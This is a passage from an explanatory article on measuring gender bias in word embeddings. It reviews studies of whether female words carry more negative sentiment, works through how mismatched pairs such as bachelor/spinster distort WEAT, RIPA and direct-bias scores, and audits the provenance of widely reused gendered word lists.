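The first sum covers the positive seed words p and the second covers the negative seed words n. PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) is the same kind of measure as the mutual information above, but with negative values set to zero. As an invented example, suppose "heiress" scores 2 with "good", 1 with "happy", 1.5 with "bad" and 0 with every other seed word. Its sentiment is 2 + 1 − 1.5, or 1.5. A word's change in sentiment is its last sentiment score minus its first.

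Schnell and Xu illustrate the method with "bull" and "cow". "Cow" scored slightly more positive in the early 1800s. Both words became more negative over the next 200 years, but "cow" fell much further and ended below "bull".

The table gives the average changes for all the pairs, including the French ones that they tested for comparison.

| Word set | Number of pairs | Average change, male words | Average change, female words | Pairs in which the male word changed more positively |
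|---|---|---|---|---|
| English nouns | 100 | +2.61 | −0.50 | 62 |
| French nouns | 100 | +0.78 | +0.77 | 48 |
| French adjectives | 191 | +0.19 | −0.22 | 100 |
| French nouns for occupations | 25 | +1.35 | +0.06 | – |

The English gap was statistically significant (p = 0.013), meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if gender made no difference. None of the French gaps was significant.

The English result supports part of Schulz's theory. The female words did worse than the male words, but mostly because the male words improved. The female words fell by half a point on average, which is too small to distinguish from no change, given 100 words and a standard deviation of about 10 points. The gap between the male and female words is modest, at about three-tenths of a standard deviation, and in 38 of the 100 pairs the female word changed more positively.

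Schnell and Xu also found regression to the mean, in which scores that are unusually high or low partly by chance tend to be closer to average when measured again. In 60 of the English pairs the female word started out more positive, so regression alone would make female words appear to decline.

They therefore split the pairs by which word had started higher. Where the female word had started higher, it fell by 2.38 on average and the male word rose by 3.45. Where the male word had started higher, both rose, the female word by 2.32 and the male word by 1.35. If regression were the whole explanation, the second group should have roughly mirrored the first, with a large gain for the female word relative to the male word. The female word's relative gain was only about one point and was not significant.

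The unequal sizes of the two groups do not explain the result either. Weighting the groups equally reduces the overall gap from 3.1 points to about 2.4. Some gap probably remains, but the female words may have had a bigger lead in the first group than the male words had in the second, which would make the comparison less fair.

Frequency is a harder problem. Between their first and last appearances in the data, the English male words became 21 times as common on average and the female words 86 times. Some female words, such as "policewoman", were new or very rare for most of the period. A rare word appears near few of the seed words, so most of the terms in its sum are zero, and its score can change a lot just because the word becomes more common. Schnell and Xu acknowledge that female words may have reflected existing biases more fully as people used them more, without changing in meaning.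 They suggest this could also explain the French results, since French has long had female forms for many nouns.

### Sentiment towards the person

A word for a person can appear near negative words in a sentence that is not negative about that person. In "the woman survived the attack", "attack" lowers the score of "woman" under a co-occurrence measure, but the sentence is not hostile to her.

Levshina and colleagues used programs that classify the attitude a sentence expresses towards one particular word. They chose seven pairs that exist in English, Chinese and Russian: woman/man, girl/boy, mother/father, daughter/son, sister/brother, wife/husband and mother-in-law/father-in-law. They collected between 75,000 and 92,000 sentences in each language, from fiction for English and Russian and from news for Chinese. One program, PyABSA, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative towards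 the person. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, labelled a smaller sample.

In English, PyABSA gave female nouns about 7% better odds of a positive label than male nouns, while GPT-3.5 found no difference between the sexes. In Chinese, neither program found a significant difference between the sexes in positive versus negative labels. In Russian, PyABSA rated male nouns a little more positively when they were singular, and also when the author was a woman, but GPT-3.5 did not.

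The neutral labels showed a clearer pattern. PyABSA labelled men neutrally more often than women in Chinese and Russian, and in English when the noun was singular. GPT-3.5 did so only in Russian, where the odds of a neutral label were 1.26 times as high for men as for women. Hoyle and colleagues found the same difference using another method and other words. This suggests that writers are more inclined to evaluate women than men, whether favourably or unfavourably.

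These labels contain many errors. On English sentences the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-3.5 was right 72% of the time and PyABSA 59%. On Russian sentences PyABSA was right only 26.5% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. It was trained mainly on customer reviews, which may not have prepared it well to judge characters in Russian novels. This many errors could hide a small difference in attitude, so the failure to find more hostility towards women does not prove that there is no difference.

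### A comparison of 45 languages

DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra (2020), in *How language shapes prejudice against women*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They used word embeddings and a test much like WEAT to compare how close male and female words were to positive words such as "love" and "lucky" and to negative words such as "abuse" and "ugly". The texts, in 45 languages, came from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

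In some of these languages, such as Spanish and Russian, most nouns have a grammatical gender. Young (2020), in *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders*, reports that male words had more positive associations than female words in 19 of the 28 gendered languages in the Common Crawl part of the study. None of the 17 languages classed as genderless showed this pattern. These included English, which has "he" and "she" but does not assign a gender to words like "table".

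English showed a significant lean towards male words in Wikipedia, although it had not in Common Crawl. Female words had an average similarity of 0.222 to the positive words and 0.214 to the negative words, while the figures for male words were 0.210 and 0.194. Female words were therefore closer to both sets, and male words scored as more positive overall only because the difference between their two figures was larger (0.016 against 0.008). The separate figures look more like the pattern in the other studies, in which women attract more evaluation of both kinds. The final score alone could be misread as showing that Wikipedia's editors write fewer nice things about women.

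DeFranza and colleagues argue that gendered languages encourage prejudice, and Young notes that the difference remained after they allowed for other influences on gender equality. But *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (2022) warns that grammatical gender affects the vectors of nouns. It cites a test in Polish that linked men with the humanities and women with science, the opposite of what psychologists have found. A skewed score in a gendered language could therefore come partly from grammar.

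The word lists are another difficulty. They contain 216 words, adapted from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and many have no real counterpart in the other list. For example, the male list has "bachelor" but "spinster" is missing from the female list, which includes "witch" without a matching "wizard". Both lists also include a cancer ("prostate cancer" and "ovarian cancer"), although "cancer" is one of the negative words. This makes it hard to tell how much a score depends on attitudes to women and how much on the choice of words.

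### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of words. Levshina and colleagues needed nouns that were common in three languages, so they tested basic words for family members, men, women and children. These words are the least likely to have become insults, because people need them every day to talk about their own mothers and sisters. Schulz's best examples, such as spinster, mistress and governess, are rarer. Schnell and Xu used a longer list and gave every pair equal weight, so a change in a rare word could affect their average as much as an equal change in a common one.

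Hoyle and colleagues also used a longer list, but "man" alone accounts for 39.9 million of the 62.7 million male nouns in their data, so their totals probably reflect how "man" and "woman" are used more than how "duke" and "duchess" are.

The studies also define sentiment differently. Co-occurrence scores and embeddings reflect everything that appears near a word, including things that happen to the person it refers to. This could matter a lot, because Pearce found that men and women both often appear near words for violence, but in different roles. Levshina and colleagues tried to isolate the writer's attitude. In Russian, DeFranza and colleagues found that the embeddings of male words were clearly more positive in both collections of text, whereas Levshina and colleagues found only a small difference, and only with the less accurate program. Both results could be right if Russian writers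 are no more hostile to women than to men but write more often about bad things happening to women. The studies also used different texts, so this is only one possible explanation.

Finally, male and female words can differ in how positive their associations are without differing in how those associations have changed. DeFranza and colleagues found that male words had more positive associations than female words in French, while Schnell and Xu found no difference in how French male and female nouns had changed since 1800. Both results can be true if the gap is old and has stayed about the same. In English, the changes could differ yet leave little gap. Female words started out more positive in 60 of the 100 English pairs, so they could have become less positive relative to the male words over two centuries and ended up roughly level with them.

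### Which pairs are unequal

The evidence against equivalence is strongest for bachelor and spinster. The adjectives in the British National Corpus, the contrast between "eligible" and "frustrated" in a much larger corpus, and the many words for old age all agree with Lakoff's observations. Nothing in these corpora suggests that the two words are interchangeable, though a complete count of the adjectives for bachelors would strengthen the evidence.

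The difference between "mother-in-law" and "father-in-law" is more surprising because their definitions are exactly parallel. GPT-3.5 gave "mother-in-law" noticeably more negative labels than "father-in-law" in English fiction, and in Russian "mother-in-law" was the most negative of all the words tested. The history of "cow" and "bull" suggests that they may not be equivalent either, but a count of the word "cow" includes both insults and references to farming.

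The evidence for daughter and son is reassuring. Levshina and colleagues took 1,000 sentences in each language, replaced each gendered word they were studying with its counterpart, and ran PyABSA again. The English sentiment labels stayed the same 87% of the time overall, and more than 90% of the time for daughter and son. The figures for brother and sister were lower, at 82% and 83%. Some of the changes will have come from context, since "pretty" is a more common compliment for a woman than for a man.

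Man/woman is harder to classify. The two words seem about equal in sentiment but differ greatly in subject matter, with "man" appearing more often in discussions of crime and "woman" in discussions of marriage. These differences are part of what bias researchers want to detect, so they are not a defect in the same sense as the age and bitterness associated with "spinster".

Researchers have not settled whether English words for women are generally more negative than words for men. The best historical evidence that they are is a modest average difference in one language, which changes in word frequency might partly explain. The studies of common words do not find the same difference. A researcher has good reason to leave "spinster" off a list of word pairs, but not to assume that the female word in every other pair has the same problem.

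## What a mismatched pair does to a bias score

Using a pair such as bachelor/spinster to measure gender bias lets attitudes toward unmarried women affect the scores of other words. The size of the error depends on the formula and on the other pairs in the list.

### Three formulas for bias

Researchers mostly use one of three formulas. Direct bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced, measures how far a list of supposedly neutral words leans along a gender axis:

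DirectBias = (1/n) Σ |cos(w, b)|^k

Here n is the number of neutral words, w is each word's vector, and b is the gender axis, a vector of length 1. The bars remove any minus sign, so a lean towards either men or women counts. The exponent k sets the strictness. When k is 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean, and when k is 0, any lean counts as 1. With k at 1, the 327 occupations in the Google News embedding scored 0.08.

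WEAT has two stages. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, first give each word an association score:

s(w, F, M) = mean of cos(w, f) − mean of cos(w, m)

F is a set of female words and M is a set of male words. The first mean covers every word f in F, and the second covers every word m in M. A positive score means that w lies closer to the female words. The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as arts words and mathematics words:

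effect size = (mean s in X − mean s in Y) / (standard deviation of s in X and Y together)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the association scores are. For arts and mathematics, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.06, with the arts words closer to the female words. To test significance, they split the target words into two new sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a bigger difference than the original split.

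The third formula is the Relational Inner Product Association (RIPA), which Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed as a replacement for WEAT. For a single pair with female word f and male word m, it is:

RIPA(w) = w · (f − m) / ‖f − m‖

This is the length of w's projection onto the line from the male word to the female word. Unlike a cosine, it is not divided by the length of w.

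With a single pair, the three formulas are closely related because each compares a word with the pair's female and male words and then divides by various vector lengths. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, point out that direct bias and the WEAT association are identical if all the word vectors have length 1 and the difference vector is not rescaled. Dividing by a length cannot remove a difference in age or tone between the paired words.

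### Splitting a pair into gender and everything else

The difference between the two words of a pair can be written as a sum:

f − m = g + c

Here g is the part due to gender, and c is everything else, including connotation, age, register, frequency and extra senses. For a perfectly matched pair, c is zero. Putting the sum into the RIPA formula gives:

RIPA(w) = (w · g + w · c) / ‖g + c‖

The term w · c is the error. It is large when the word being scored is closely related to the mismatch, and zero when the word is unrelated to it. The mismatch usually increases the denominator too, which shrinks the part of the score that measures gender.

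An invented embedding with only three dimensions makes this easier to see. Negative numbers in the gender column mean male.

| Word | Gender | Pleasantness | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bachelor | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| spinster | 1 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| bitter | 0 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

In this embedding, "bitter" is unpleasant and slightly old but has no gender. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (2, 0, 0), which has only a gender component. The dot product of that vector with "bitter" is 0, so "bitter" correctly gets a RIPA score of 0.

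Subtracting "bachelor" from "spinster" gives (2, −1, 0.7). The gender part g is again (2, 0, 0), so the mismatch c is (0, −1, 0.7). The dot product with "bitter" is now (−0.8 × −1) + (0.3 × 0.7), or 1.01. Dividing this by the length of the difference vector, about 2.34, gives a score of about 0.43. The highest possible score for a vector as long as that of "bitter" is about 0.85, so "bitter" scores about half the female maximum despite having no gender component.

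The other two formulas go wrong in the same way. The direct bias calculation first scales every word vector to length 1, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

| Score for "bitter" | With man/woman | With bachelor/spinster |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias (k = 1) | 0 | 0.46 |
| WEAT association | 0 | 0.84 |
| RIPA | 0 | 0.43 |

A mismatch can also reverse a real association. Suppose "tyrant" has the same pleasantness and age as "bitter" but leans male, with a gender value of −0.3. Its RIPA score is −0.30 with man/woman but 0.17 with bachelor/spinster, so the mismatched pair makes a male-leaning word appear to lean female.

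Researchers can't read off g and c like this in a real embedding, because none of the 300 dimensions has a label and no word pair is known to differ only in gender. They can see that two pairs point in different directions, but not which is closer to g. The sum shows how the error arises but not how to correct it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues do show what a RIPA score means in terms of the original text. If a word2vec embedding reproduced the word counts perfectly, the score for a single pair would be:

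RIPA(w) = K × log( p(w | f) / p(w | m) )

Here p(w | f) is the probability of finding w near the female word, p(w | m) is the same probability for the male word, and K is a positive number that depends on the pair. With bachelor/spinster, the score for "bitter" would depend on how much more often "bitter" appears near "spinster" than near "bachelor". Linguists make the same comparison when they study collocates, so the adjectives in the British National Corpus are a direct guide to c.

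Real embeddings can exaggerate the gender associations in their training text. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that stereotyped words such as "nurse" had an average absolute gender score of 0.45, compared with 0.25 when calculated from the text alone. Randomly chosen neutral words scored about 0.12 by both measures. This is probably because an embedding places words with similar contexts close together even if they seldom occur side by side. The embedding might exaggerate the link between "spinster" and "bitter" in the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

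They also argue that the choice of pair hardly matters for RIPA, and that king/queen would give nearly the same scores as man/woman. Their argument assumes that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and therefore the same c. The argument is correct when this assumption holds, but bachelor/spinster is a problem because its difference vector is not close to those of the other pairs. The assumption can also fail for ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that "surgeon" has a male RIPA score with he/she and a female one with man/woman.

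### When more pairs help

The usual remedy is to use several pairs. If they all share the same gender part, g, the average of their difference vectors is g plus the average of their mismatches. In the invented embedding, adding man/woman to bachelor/spinster halves the average mismatch and lowers the score for "bitter" from 0.43 to 0.24. Adding nine well-matched pairs instead of one lowers the score to 0.05, which few researchers would notice.

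Unrelated mismatches also tend to cancel when averaged. If they are of similar size, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so it is about a third the size of a single pair's mismatch with ten pairs and a tenth with a hundred.

Averaging over many word pairs does not remove mismatches that all go in the same direction. Suppose a list has ten pairs, each with half the mismatch of bachelor/spinster, so that every female word suggests someone a little older and less pleasant than its male counterpart does. No single pair looks very bad, but the average mismatch equals the mismatch of each pair, so "bitter" scores 0.24 whether the list has ten such pairs or a thousand.

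Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender axis with principal component analysis, not a simple average. The method looks for the axis b, of length 1, that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ (dᵢ · b)²

Each dᵢ is the difference vector of one pair. Squaring gives pairs with long difference vectors extra influence. A mismatch at right angles to the gender direction makes a difference vector longer, so bachelor/spinster has slightly more influence than man/woman.

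| Pairs used | Score for "bitter", average | Score for "bitter", principal component |
|---|---|---|
| bachelor/spinster only | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| bachelor/spinster and one sound pair | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| bachelor/spinster and nine sound pairs | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ten pairs with half the mismatch each, all leaning the same way | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last row shows why principal component analysis does not remove a mismatch that the pairs share. The method finds what the pairs have in common, which here is both gender and the mismatch, so the axis includes both. The clear axis that Bolukbasi and colleagues found is good evidence that their ten pairs share a direction, but that direction could include something besides gender.

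A few unusual pairs can also largely determine the axis. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, computed difference vectors for 25 gendered pairs in BERT, an early language model. The vectors had little in common, and the first principal component mostly followed two pairs that differed from the rest. When the researchers removed those two, the component represented the other 23 better. They recommend comparing the axis with each pair's direction before using it. This check would reveal a single mismatched pair such as bachelor/spinster in a list of otherwise sound pairs, but not a skew that all the pairs share.

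### Which methods depend on the pairing

Principal component analysis needs to know which female word goes with which male word, and WEAT does not. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, make this distinction, and the algebra of Schröder and colleagues shows why it holds. They rewrite the WEAT association as:

s(w, F, M) = (w / ‖w‖) · (F̄ − M̄)

F̄ is the average of the female word vectors after scaling each to length 1, and M̄ is the same average for the male words. The formula uses only these two averages, so reordering the male words would not change any score.

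A simple average of difference vectors does not depend on the pairing either. Adding "queen minus king" to "girl minus boy" gives the same total as adding "queen minus boy" to "girl minus king". The pairing matters in principal component analysis because the method squares each pair's contribution before adding the results.

An invented embedding with two dimensions, gender and age, shows how mismatched pairs can affect averaging and principal component analysis differently. In it, "boy" is at (−1, −1.5), "girl" at (1, −1.5), "king" at (−1, 1.5) and "queen" at (1, 1.5). The matched pairs, boy/girl and king/queen, both have a difference vector of (2, 0), which lies entirely along the gender dimension. Pairing "boy" with "queen" and "king" with "girl" gives (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their average is still (2, 0), but the squares add up to 8 along the gender dimension and 18 along the age dimension,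 so principal component analysis gives age as the "gender" axis.

Schröder and colleagues use the same arrangement of vectors, without the words, to prove that direct bias can give a neutral word the highest possible score and a completely gendered word a score of zero. Boy/queen is an unlikely pair, but governors/governesses comes close to it because it mixes gender with rank and occupation. Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling the pairs in real lists gives a less coherent axis.

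WEAT avoids this problem, but mismatched words still affect it. The female and male sets must balance as wholes, so an unflattering word for men elsewhere in the list could in principle offset an unflattering word for women. If nothing offsets it, the mismatch remains in F̄ − M̄. In the three-dimensional example, the WEAT association of "bitter" falls from 0.84 to 0.42 when one sound pair, "man" and "woman", is added to the sets, and to 0.08 when nine are added.

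The effect size has some further protection because it compares two sets of targets. Writing C for the mismatch between the female and male sets, the error in the top of the fraction is:

(X̄ − Ȳ) · C

X̄ and Ȳ are the averages of the two target sets, again after scaling each word to length 1. If the targets in X and Y are equally pleasant and equally associated with old age, a mismatch between the gendered words in pleasantness and age cancels out. It does not cancel if one target set is more pleasant or more associated with old age than the other, which is quite possible when a test compares "home" and "wedding" with "salary" and "office". A careful researcher would therefore check both the target words and the gendered words for these differences.

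### How word choice and frequency affect WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when WEAT uses one female word, one male word and one word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible, unless the two target words have equal association scores. This is because the effect size is the difference between the two scores divided by their standard deviation, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the size of the difference between them.

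The same result occurs with real embeddings. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when "masculine" and "feminine" represented the sexes, but as more female when "man" and "woman" did. Both results had an effect size of 2 and were highly significant by the test. "Dog" also scored as more female than "cat" with an effect size of 2, although the underlying difference was only 0.001.

The changes of direction are a real problem because both pairs look like reasonable choices. The statistical significance is weaker evidence than it seems, because two target words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5 whatever the words are. Caliskan and colleagues had also said that WEAT can only compare sets of target concepts, and their arts and mathematics test had eight words in each of its four sets. With longer lists, the effect size does not have to be extreme. The proof is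 therefore a strong argument against very short lists, but a weaker one against WEAT as its inventors used it.

A difference in frequency between the two words in a pair can make a neutral word look biased. In embeddings such as word2vec, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and a cosine divides by that length. Suppose a neutral word of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with both words in a pair, whose vectors have lengths of 2 and 2.5. Its cosines with them are 0.5 and 0.4, so it appears to lean towards the word with the shorter vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT treats such a word as neutral only if the two words in the pair are equally common. RIPA avoids this error because it subtracts one word's vector from the other's before dividing.

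They thought the problem would often go unnoticed in gender research because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts. But *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the English Wikipedia, "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she", "man" 1.9 times as common as "woman", and "son" 1.8 times as common as "daughter". "Girl" and "female" are more common than their counterparts, but the male word is more common in most of the pairs. Averaging over the pairs is therefore unlikely to remove the mismatch in frequency.

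To find out how much this matters, Valentini and colleagues put all the words of Wikipedia in random order and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling removes every association between words but leaves their frequencies unchanged, so a sound measure should show no bias. Yet when they averaged the scores from five shuffles, common words still had a male bias that increased with frequency, both in word2vec and in GloVe, another widely used type of embedding, and a researcher could mistake this for a finding about society.

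In a more direct test, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia text until the word appeared 10,000 times, down from almost 12 million. "She" remained about as common as before. The deletions were random, so the remaining uses of "he" should have had much the same contexts. In GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" then appeared more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could appear more male than "wrestler". Few real texts are this unbalanced, but the experiment shows that frequency can change the direction of a score even when meaning stays the same.

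Word frequency also affects the difference vectors themselves. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe on a billion words of English, then trained it again after doubling the sentences that contained "boy". The length of the boy/girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man/woman, and its direction moved relative to the other pairs. The man/woman figure gives some idea of how much vectors shift from retraining alone. The rest of the boy/girl change is a small but clear example of a change that has nothing to do with what the words mean.

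Valentini and colleagues scored words without embeddings, by how much more often each word appears near female words than near male ones. They found no clear trend with word frequency, although the scores leaned slightly male throughout. A method like this would not fix the mismatch between "bachelor" and "spinster", because it would still count "bitter" as female if "bitter" appears more often near "spinster" than near "bachelor".

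Newer models add a complication because many of their vectors point in nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, two randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine of 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, adjusted the vectors in seven models to spread them out evenly, then ran the ten original WEAT tests on each. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance. The adjustment corrects the model's overall geometry but cannot make mismatched words equivalent. It could even enlarge a mismatch, because it stretches directions in which the vectors vary little.

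### Is the negativity of spinster the bias itself?

The main objection to treating c as an error is that the negativity of "spinster" is itself gender bias, so discarding the pair would hide that bias.

The objection is right about one question and wrong about another. If the question is how people write about unmarried women, then c is the answer. The researcher can treat "spinster" and "bachelor" as the words to be measured and use man/woman as a baseline:

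(spinster − bachelor) − (woman − man) = (0, −1, 0.7) = c

In the invented embedding, being an unmarried woman lowers pleasantness by 1 point and raises age by 0.7 points, beyond any general difference between women and men.

If the question is whether "surgeon" leans male, the same c distorts the score. Suppose "surgeon" has no gender in the embedding but is fairly pleasant and slightly old, at (0, 0.4, 0.2). It scores 0 with man/woman. With bachelor/spinster, its dot product is (0.4 × −1) + (0.2 × 0.7), or −0.26, and its RIPA score is about −0.11, a lean towards men. "Surgeon" gets this male score because people respect surgeons and look down on spinsters, even though the text contains no link between surgeons and men.

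A male score for "surgeon" on the bachelor–spinster pair does show that writers do not think of surgeons as being like spinsters. But "holiday" and "sunshine" would also score as male for that reason, though neither word refers to men. Readers will mistake the score for "surgeon" for a statement about men and women in surgery.

Frequency raises the same issue. Valentini and colleagues regard the much greater frequency of "he" than "she" as a bias in its own right, which researchers can measure by counting. They object only when this difference affects a score meant to measure the contexts in which men and women appear. A researcher can report both results as separate numbers.

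Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations with eight everyday female words and eight male ones, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. Such a close match would be very unlikely if the word lists mostly captured something other than gender, so one could argue that the contamination is too small to matter in practice. But the correlation only shows that the occupations are in roughly the right order and spacing. It would be the same if a mismatch moved every occupation the same distance towards "male". "Surgeon is more male than nurse" is therefore a safer conclusion than "surgeon leans male", which depends on the zero point being right.

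According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, researchers first used WEAT to show that embeddings contain the same associations as people, and only later to predict how biased a system would be. An association with unmarried women could count as evidence that embeddings contain human associations, but a developer using the score to predict a system's bias needs to know what it measures before acting on it.

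It is harder to separate the effect of gender from a flaw in the word pairs when every pair is skewed in the same direction. If "spinster" is more negative than "bachelor" but "woman" is no more negative than "man", the negativity clearly comes from the one pair. If nearly all female words were slightly more negative than their counterparts, a researcher could call that a flaw in the list or part of what gender means in that society. The algebra cannot settle this, because a skew shared by every pair looks exactly like an effect of gender. The choice of words matters even among ordinary lists. Antoniak and Mimno compared sets of female words from different papers, using a collection of reviews of history books and biographies, and found that the sets varied widely in how close they were to unpleasant words. A researcher who used only one set could easily have mistaken a property of the list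 for a general attitude to women.

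## Audits of the lists researchers use

The Hugging Face list that pairs "bachelor" with both "spinster" and "maiden" began as working material for a 2018 paper. Researchers have since copied it many times, and several teams have examined it and similar lists.

### Where the bachelor/spinster list came from

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, wanted to confine information about gender to a single number in each word's vector, so that a developer could delete that number and keep the rest. Their training program pushes this number towards opposite extremes for words for men and words for women. In the rest of the vector, it keeps neutral words at right angles to a gender axis, the average difference between the two words' vectors across a set of gendered pairs.

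Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words using the definitions in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. They do not say who matched the words in their "set of predefined gender word pairs" or what rule that person followed. A WordNet definition can establish that a spinster is a woman, but not that "spinster" is a fair match for "bachelor".

Three of the 222 pairs in the published list involve bachelors: bachelor/spinster, bachelors/spinsters and bachelor/maiden. Each pair has the same weight in the average, so if Zhao and colleagues used the whole list, these three made up less than 1.5% of the axis, too little to distort it much on their own. The greater risk is that other mismatched pairs, such as governors/governesses and stud/minx, skew the axis in the same direction.

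Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their embedding could identify gendered pairs. Each question offered four pairs, such as waiter/waitress, doctor/nurse, dog/cat and cup/lid, and the correct answer was the one most like he/she. Their embedding was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for an ordinary GloVe embedding. However, it had been trained on 20 of the 22 correct pairs. On the 40 questions that used the other two, it scored 75% and GloVe scored 57.5%. These scores don't measure equivalence, because the words in a pair can differ in tone or in the age they imply even when the pair is the best match for he/she among four options.

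The pair list has "tailor" as the male counterpart of "seamstress", but the test material includes "tailor" among jobs that people stereotypically associate with women, according to the catalogue that Antoniak and Mimno compiled.

### How the list spread

In 2020 the list became part of a widely available dataset. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained programs to judge whether a sentence is about, addressed to or written by a man or a woman. They compared their method with a simple one that used existing word lists, including the one from Zhao and colleagues. The word-list part of their dataset, which is on Hugging Face under the same title, has 222 entries.

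The word order confirms that the Hugging Face copy derives from the 2018 list. Antoniak and Mimno print the first 33 female words from the 2018 list, and the Hugging Face copy has the same 33 in the same order, with "spinster" eighth and "goddesses" misspelled as "godesses" in both.

In *md gender bias*, the Hugging Face program that loads the copy, the developers also misleadingly describe it as a list of common nouns with a masculine and a feminine variant. But "his" and "her" are not nouns, nor are "fraternal" and "sororal" or "fathered" and "mothered", and "semen" and "female ejaculation" are not variants of one noun. The list also pairs "cialis" with "viagra", which someone relying on the description would have little reason to expect.

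Dinan and colleagues criticised word lists for what they leave out. A list cannot show that "bag" is an insult to a woman in "old bag" but harmless elsewhere. It also omits words that have no gender by definition but that writers use mostly about one sex. When the researchers deleted the listed gendered words from Wikipedia biographies, a program trained on the remaining text still classified passages as masculine, feminine or neutral with 79% average accuracy, compared with 82% before. They did not question whether the paired words match.

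*How Far Can It Go?* (2023), a study of methods for reducing bias in text classifiers, uses a shortened version of the 2018 list. Its appendix credits the words to a 2021 paper by Kaneko and Bollegala, but they follow the order of the 2018 list. "Spinster" and "spinsters" are missing from their expected places. The researchers explain that they kept only words their model stores whole, because some language models split less common words into fragments. "Spinster" therefore seems to have dropped out because of how the model stores it. The filter did not remove mismatches among common words, so "maiden", "chick", "cow" and "dowry" all remain. "Lady" and "ladies" each appear four times because the original list pairs them with several male words, which would give them extra influence on any average that includes the repeats.

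Schnell and Xu's study of semantic change also used the list, so a choice somebody made while building one embedding has affected work on history, dialogue and text classification.

### A survey of 178 sets of words

To find out how common this kind of borrowing is, Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. A seed set is a group of words that stands for one concept, such as women, careers or unpleasantness. They recorded where each paper's words came from, as far as they could tell.

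| Source of the words | Papers, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the texts under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Online workers | 2 |
| Population data, such as a census | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 18 because some papers drew on several sources. Seven papers (39%) reused words from earlier bias research, most often from Bolukbasi and colleagues or Caliskan and colleagues. This figure counts papers, not word lists, and the sample contains only well-known work, so it gives a rough idea of how common reuse is, not a rate for the whole field.

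Reusing a list lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones, and mistakes in a widely used list are more likely to have been noticed. But Antoniak and Mimno found that researchers often adopted a list simply because an earlier paper had used it. A list may not suit a different kind of text, because a word that is common and neutral in news articles may be rare in novels or have another meaning there.

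Antoniak and Mimno had difficulty even finding the words. Some were buried in computer code, and they never found the full list for one paper. In more than one project, different documents gave contradictory versions. Antoniak and Mimno class the 2018 paper among those that drew on existing resources, because it took material from SemEval, a series of language-technology competitions. But that material supplied unrelated pairs such as cup/lid for the test, so it does not explain where bachelor/spinster came from.

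The survey also found lists with built-in assumptions about what a researcher is trying to measure. One set for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so any test that uses it to check whether writers associate women with housework would find a connection. A set for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The unpleasant words in the original WEAT include "cancer" and "divorce", which some texts may mention more often with one group than another.

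### What the coherence score measures

Antoniak and Mimno devised a score, called coherence, for how well two seed sets separate along the axis that a researcher builds from them. The calculation starts by ranking every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to the axis. The next step is to find the average rank of the words in each set and take the difference:

Coherence = |R₁ − R₂|

R₁ and R₂ are the two average ranks, and the result is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the female words in an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words have an average rank of 1,000 and the male words 9,000, the difference is 8,000, or 0.8 after dividing by the vocabulary size. If both sets were scattered evenly through the ranking, the score would be close to 0.

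They trained embeddings on 28,472 Wikipedia articles and averaged the score over 20 random resamplings of the text. Two lists of male and female words got very different scores.

| List | Female words | Male words | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | sister, mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her | brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him | 0.909 |
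| Zhao and colleagues | countrywoman, sororal, witches, maidservant, mothers, diva, actress, spinster… | countryman, fraternal, wizards, manservant, fathers, divo, actor, bachelor… | 0.375 |

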